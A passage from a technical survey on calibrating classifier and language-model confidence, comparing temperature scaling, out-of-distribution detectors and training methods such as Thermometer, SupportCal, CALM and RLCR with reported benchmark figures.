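One likely reason is that LogitNorm already has much of the effect of a high temperature. The logits of familiar images had an average length of 1.48, about the same as ordinary logits of length 12.80 divided by 9. At that size, the softmax confidence already depends on all the gaps between logits, so raising T further changes the ranking less. With ten times as many classes, a gain of 0.2 points hardly justifies two extra passes through the network. The energy score did better than plain confidence on the ordinary networks but worse on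 the LogitNorm ones.

Lee and colleagues found that plain confidence on a network trained with generated outliers usually beat ODIN on an ordinary network, and that adding ODIN to the outlier-trained network improved detection further. But ODIN did not make up for training on outliers unlike those in the test. With the CIFAR-10 networks that had learned to reject only house numbers, ODIN lowered FPR95 on TinyImageNet from 90.1% to 87.8% for one architecture and raised it from 89.9% to 91.6% for another.

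Changes to the training images can help one detector and harm another. *OpenOOD v1.5* tested AugMix, which distorts training images without changing their labels, and RegMixup, which adds a Mixup loss to the ordinary loss. The table gives the change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Training and dataset | Detector | Similar images | Dissimilar images |
|---|---|---|---|
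| AugMix, ImageNet | Plain confidence | +1.47 | +1.44 |
| AugMix, ImageNet | ASH | +3.99 | +0.31 |
| RegMixup, ImageNet-200 | Plain confidence | +0.79 | +0.68 |
| RegMixup, ImageNet-200 | ASH | −3.00 | −1.16 |

AugMix with ASH reached 82.16% on similar ImageNet images, the best result in the benchmark, and AugMix raised accuracy by 1.5 points. *OpenOOD v1.5* suggests that varied distortions teach the network to rely less on incidental patterns, which unfamiliar images may share. RegMixup improved accuracy and plain confidence on ImageNet-200 but made ASH worse, which a developer who checked only the first two would have missed.

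For networks trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, because these depend less on the size of particular activations. A stable detector can still perform poorly, as KNN did on images similar to the ImageNet training classes. If the unfamiliar inputs are likely to resemble the training classes, plain confidence is worth including in the comparison, since it needs no extra computation and beat both ODIN and KNN on similar images for both ImageNet networks.

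## Overconfidence in language models and the choice between rescaling and retraining

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, like an image classifier with tens of thousands of classes. Temperature scaling works on these logits in the same way, but "temperature" and "confidence" can each mean more than one thing here:

- The sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Mattei and Loureiro note that users usually adjust it by feel, to make the text more or less varied.
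- The calibration temperature is the fitted one described earlier. Software can use it to report confidence without changing which tokens the model picks.
- Stated confidence is part of the text, as when a model writes that it is 90% sure. The 90% need not match any probability inside the model.

### Tokens and whole answers

Next-token calibration compares the model's confidence in each token with how often that token comes next, but users usually care about whole answers. In multiple choice the two coincide, because a single token, such as "B", is the whole answer. Applying the softmax to the logits of the four option letters turns the model into an ordinary four-class classifier.

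A free-form question can have one answer with many wordings. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define confidence as the total probability of all texts with the same meaning. They estimate it by sampling 50 answers, grouping them by meaning (usually with the help of another language model), and taking the share in the largest group.

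Dividing the token logits by T does not scale a language model's confidence in an answer in the usual way, because that confidence can be spread over several wordings. Suppose the first token is "Paris" with a probability of 40%, "It's" with 40% or "Rome" with 20%, and "Paris" always follows "It's". The model's confidence in Paris is then 80%, the sum of the first two probabilities.

| What T scales | T = 1 | T = 2 | T very large |
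|---|---|---|---|
| Each token's logits | 80.0% | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The two answers, Paris and Rome | 80.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

If the model is right on only 60% of such questions, no token temperature can correct it, because two of the three possible first tokens lead to the answer "Paris".

Scaling the probabilities of complete texts would require a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten-token answers, that is about 10^47 texts, so software scales the probabilities of each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature T in this way can lower the entropy of the whole text instead of raising it. In their example, a text has two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with a probability of 51%. The second is 1 with a probability of 51% if the first is 1, but only 1% if the first is 0. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the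 whole text from 1.077 to 1.053, because the model starts more often with a 0, after which the second token is almost certain.

### What training does to calibration

Pretrained models are fairly well calibrated even on whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using maths and trivia questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference.

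Their explanation builds on the argument that training should already have made any simple adjustment that lowers the loss. Adjusting the probability of a whole answer means making every wording of it more or less likely. To do this one token at a time, the network must predict, before the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is plausible when the answer is a capital city, but not when it takes a long calculation. When pretrained models reasoned step by step on maths problems, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

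Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, more often causes overconfidence. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which still minimises cross-entropy. Preference training then favours responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct final answers. Neither goal requires accurate probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, in one family of Mistral models, calibration stayed fairly good after supervised fine-tuning but became much worse after preference training.

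The table shows ECE on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the pretrained models in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, and Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the post-trained ones in *SupportCal*.

| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 32.4% |
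| Gemma-3-12B | 4.4% | 38.0% |

The two groups may have used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The 2025 paper also compared stages of post-training for Llama-3.1-8B. ECE was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after preference training and 25.2% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so most of the increase came from preference training.

Larger models were less overconfident. Among the post-trained Gemma 3 models, ECE fell from 50.4% at 4 billion parameters to 30.1% at 27 billion. These are small models by 2026 standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how overconfident the largest commercial models are.

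### One temperature on labelled questions

The simplest correction is to fit one temperature to the option logits on labelled questions, as for an image classifier. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the calibration of a preference-trained model on several tasks. Later results show that a temperature often transfers badly.

Two papers tested temperature scaling on Llama-2-Chat 7B with MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, fitted temperatures on exam questions, while Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted them on general instructions and responses. Each paper also proposed a more flexible method.

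| Source | Data used for fitting | Method | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | The same subject | One temperature | 26.0% | 6.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | The other 56 subjects | One temperature | 26.0% | 11.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | The other 56 subjects | Temperature predicted for each subject | 26.0% | 7.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | General instructions | One temperature | 29.8% | 27.0% |
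| Xie and colleagues | General instructions | Temperature predicted for each token | 29.8% | 12.5% |

The starting values differ partly because Shen's team averaged ECE over subjects and Xie's team pooled all the questions. Even so, the choice of data mattered, since a single temperature worked well when fitted on exam questions and hardly at all when fitted on general text. Only a few tokens in an ordinary response carry the answer, so a temperature fitted on such responses mostly reflects the other tokens.

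### A temperature for each task or token

Thermometer, the method of Shen and colleagues, predicts a temperature for a task that has no labels:

1. Collect labelled questions from many other tasks.
2. Train a small network that reads the language model's internal features for each question and outputs a temperature.
3. Average these temperatures within each task, and adjust the small network to lower the cross-entropy at that average. A mild penalty discourages extreme temperatures.
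4. For a new task, run the unlabelled questions through both networks and use the average predicted temperature.

Thermometer resembles the multi-domain method for images, which also predicts temperatures from features. It lowered ECE in all 57 MMLU subjects and made the model only about 0.5% slower. It also beat a temperature fitted directly on the new task when fewer than about 30 labelled questions were available. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, it was not clearly better than one shared temperature.

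Xie and colleagues instead add one layer to the language model to predict a temperature for every token. When the model's most likely token is right, they train the layer with the usual cross-entropy loss. When it is wrong, they use a uniform distribution as the target, which pushes the temperature up. Much of the gain comes from this loss. On MMLU, the layer reached an ECE of 12.5% with it and 22.6% with ordinary cross-entropy.

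The per-token method also helped on free-form questions, where confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the response. On TriviaQA, it reduced ECE from 22.1% to 6.9%, while a single temperature reduced it to 18.7%. For Qwen-7B-Chat, ECE fell only from 27.2% to 25.4%.

### Fitting a temperature without labels

If the pretrained version of a model is well calibrated, its probabilities can replace labels when fitting the post-trained model's temperature. Simply choosing the temperature that brings the two models' probabilities closest together gives too high a value if they prefer different answers to some questions. Suppose the post-trained model answers "yes" to a yes/no question and the pretrained model gives "yes" a probability of 40%. Scaling can lower the post-trained model's confidence in "yes" towards 50% but never below it, so the closest match on this question is an infinite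 temperature.

DACA, which Luo, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves out every question on which the models disagree. In the SupportCal tests, the typical pair of models disagreed on 29% of MedMCQA questions and 47% of questions in MathQA, a set of maths word problems. Putting about half of these questions back improved calibration, but putting all of them back lost much of the benefit.

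SupportCal therefore gives each disagreement a weight:

1. Run the post-trained model and its pretrained version on unlabelled questions, and store the probability of each option.
2. Give a weight of 1 to each question on which they agree.
3. For the rest, divide the pretrained model's probability for the post-trained model's answer by its probability for its own favourite. Call this ratio u.
4. Compute the same ratio for a few other pretrained models of similar size, and call the average c. Choose the combination of models that gives the most support overall.
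5. Use u × c as the weight.
6. Fit the temperature that minimises the weighted Kullback-Leibler divergence between the pretrained probabilities and the scaled ones.

Suppose the post-trained model answers B, while its pretrained version gives A 40% and B 30%. Then u is 0.75, and if c is 0.8, the weight is 0.6. If the pretrained version had given A 80% and B 4%, u would be 0.05 and, with the same c, the weight would be 0.04. The other models affect only the weights, so the temperature still matches the model's own pretrained version.

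The table gives average ECE for 12 post-trained models on MedMCQA and seven on MathQA.

| Method | MedMCQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.9% | 26.4% |
| Asking for stated confidence | 38.3% | 52.2% |
| Averaging over different orders of the options | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| DACA | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| SupportCal | 5.1% | 5.7% |

DACA already achieved most of the improvement. SupportCal's results also varied between models. On MathQA, it cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 37.0% to 0.9%, but that of Yi-1.5-9B only from 37.3% to 11.3%. On tweet sentiment, SupportCal's average ECE was still 15.1%, compared with 16.6% for DACA. A method like this copies the pretrained model's errors, so it is worth checking on at least some labelled questions.

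Luo, Lin and colleagues did not compare SupportCal with a temperature fitted on labels. DACA did slightly better than such a temperature for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU (8.6% compared with 9.7%), but each subject had few labelled questions for fitting it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found a small advantage for labels. Their method, Dual-Align, also matches how steadily the two models' preference for an answer builds up from layer to layer. It cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 1.5% for a temperature fitted on labels. For Qwen2.5-14B, the ECE was 2.4% with Dual-Align and 2.3% with the fitted temperature.

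### Training the model and its calibration together

A developer who can change the weights might look for a model that needs no separate temperature for each task. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, propose a method called CALM, which replaces each token's logit z_k with:

z_k / τ_k + l_k

Each token in the vocabulary has its own temperature τ_k and constant l_k. CALM is called bilevel because it solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to fine-tune the model's weights to minimise cross-entropy with the adjusted logits. The outer problem is to find the temperatures and constants that give the resulting model the highest entropy on held-out inputs. The outer problem uses no labels and relies on the assumption that the model is overconfident. An exact solution would take too much compute for a large model, so CALM approximates it with a few inner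 training steps at a time.

Jin and colleagues tested four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted both methods once on general instructions and once on similar multiple-choice questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | No correction | Temperature, general data | CALM, general data | Temperature, similar questions | CALM, similar questions |
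|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 17.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 25.3% |

CALM beat temperature scaling on three of the four models with general data, but temperature scaling did better on all four with similar questions, by a wide margin on two. CALM may have done worse there because it made five passes over only 2,000 questions, and repeated passes over a small dataset tend to cause overconfidence.

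CALM's largest calibration gain, on Mistral-7B with general data, came with its largest drop in accuracy, from 59.8% to 51.6%. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on Llama-3.1 and by less than one point on OLMo-2, and rose slightly on Vicuna. Llama-3.1 also lost 5.8 points on average across five other benchmarks. Jin and colleagues selected each method's settings for low ECE and allowed accuracy to fall by up to a fifth. Results for Llama-3.1 and Mistral varied considerably between training runs.

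CALM was also trained on one set of free-form questions and tested on another. The average calibration error of whole answers fell from 8.5% to 6.7%, but this test did not include temperature scaling.

### Rewarding accurate stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its confidence accurately. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from it:

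Reward = r − (q − r)²

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The method is called RLCR.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence scores 0.09 on average, while stating 50% scores 0.25. In general, the best confidence to state is the true chance p, which scores p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this, because an accurately stated 50% would score −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0.

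Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested the model on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Ordinary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
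| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

With the ordinary reward, ECE equalled the error rate, as if the model had stated 100% confidence every time. Rescaling could lower that confidence but could not make it differ between right and wrong answers. RLCR's stated confidence did differ, but only moderately, with a correct answer having a 69% chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one. The low ECE on HotpotQA makes the result look stronger than it is, because stating 62% confidence for every question would also give an ECE near zero. The Brier score shows a smaller gain, 0.21 for RLCR compared with about 0.24 for constant 62% confidence.

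In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that RLCR can reduce accuracy. Their method asks the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises high confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong, and any difference between the two confidences if the answer is right. They trained on maths problems and tested on maths and other tasks. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

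| Model and tasks | Ordinary reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6%, 32% | 66.0%, 16% | 66.1%, 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 47.2%, 48% | 51.0%, 22% | 51.6%, 17% |
| Llama-8B, maths | 59.5%, 35% | 52.1%, 29% | 56.7%, 25% |
| Llama-8B, other tasks | 40.5%, 53% | 42.1%, 28% | 43.3%, 19% |

On maths, RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 7.4 points and RL-ARC lowered it by 2.8. On other tasks, both methods were more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning for these two models. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost a little accuracy on both kinds of task. An ECE of 17% to 19% on unfamiliar tasks is still high. Neither paper reports temperature scaling as a baseline, so the size of any gain over it is unknown.

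*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples several answers to each question during training and rewards agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones. It doesn't use the model's stated confidence, which can vary between answers with the same meaning.

### Models available only through an online service

Some services return token probabilities but not logits. Temperature scaling, DACA and SupportCal need only the probabilities. The reference model can come from a different developer. Luo, Wang and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA using the much smaller pretrained Gemma-3-12B, and its ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. Thermometer and the per-token method need the model's internal features, so they can't be used with these services.

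For free-form answers, a user can ask the model whether its answer is correct and read the probability it assigns to "yes". This creates a two-class problem whose probabilities a temperature can correct. With this approach, DACA cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0% to 5.2% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

If the service returns only text, the user can ask the same question repeatedly and treat each answer's share of the responses as its confidence. If the true share is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with ten samples and about 6 with 50. Post-trained models are often overconfident by this measure too, so the shares still need checking against labelled questions. Temperature scaling can correct them only partly, because an answer that appears in every sample keeps a confidence of 100% at any temperature. Asking the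 model to state its confidence takes a single call, but in the SupportCal tests, stated confidence without special training was less accurate than the uncorrected token probabilities.

### ODIN's input step and text

ODIN's input step can't be applied directly to text, because it changes each pixel by a small amount, such as 0.0014, and tokens are discrete. The closest equivalent would be to change the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. These numbers are continuous, so one can use a gradient to move each of them by ε in the direction that raises confidence.

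The language-model studies above deal with calibration and do not test such a step, so they do not show whether it would work. It would need its own ε, because embeddings lack the fixed 0-to-1 range of pixels. Longer texts also have more embedding values to change, so the same ε could raise their scores more whether or not they were familiar. The step would help only if familiar texts had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones, and the evidence for that pattern comes from images.

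ODIN's high temperature is easier to transfer to language models, since it needs only logits. With four answer options, it would rank questions by the mean gap between the largest logit and the others (U1). Over a whole vocabulary, most of those gaps would involve tokens unrelated to the question, which would add noise much as the lowest logits did for image models with many classes.
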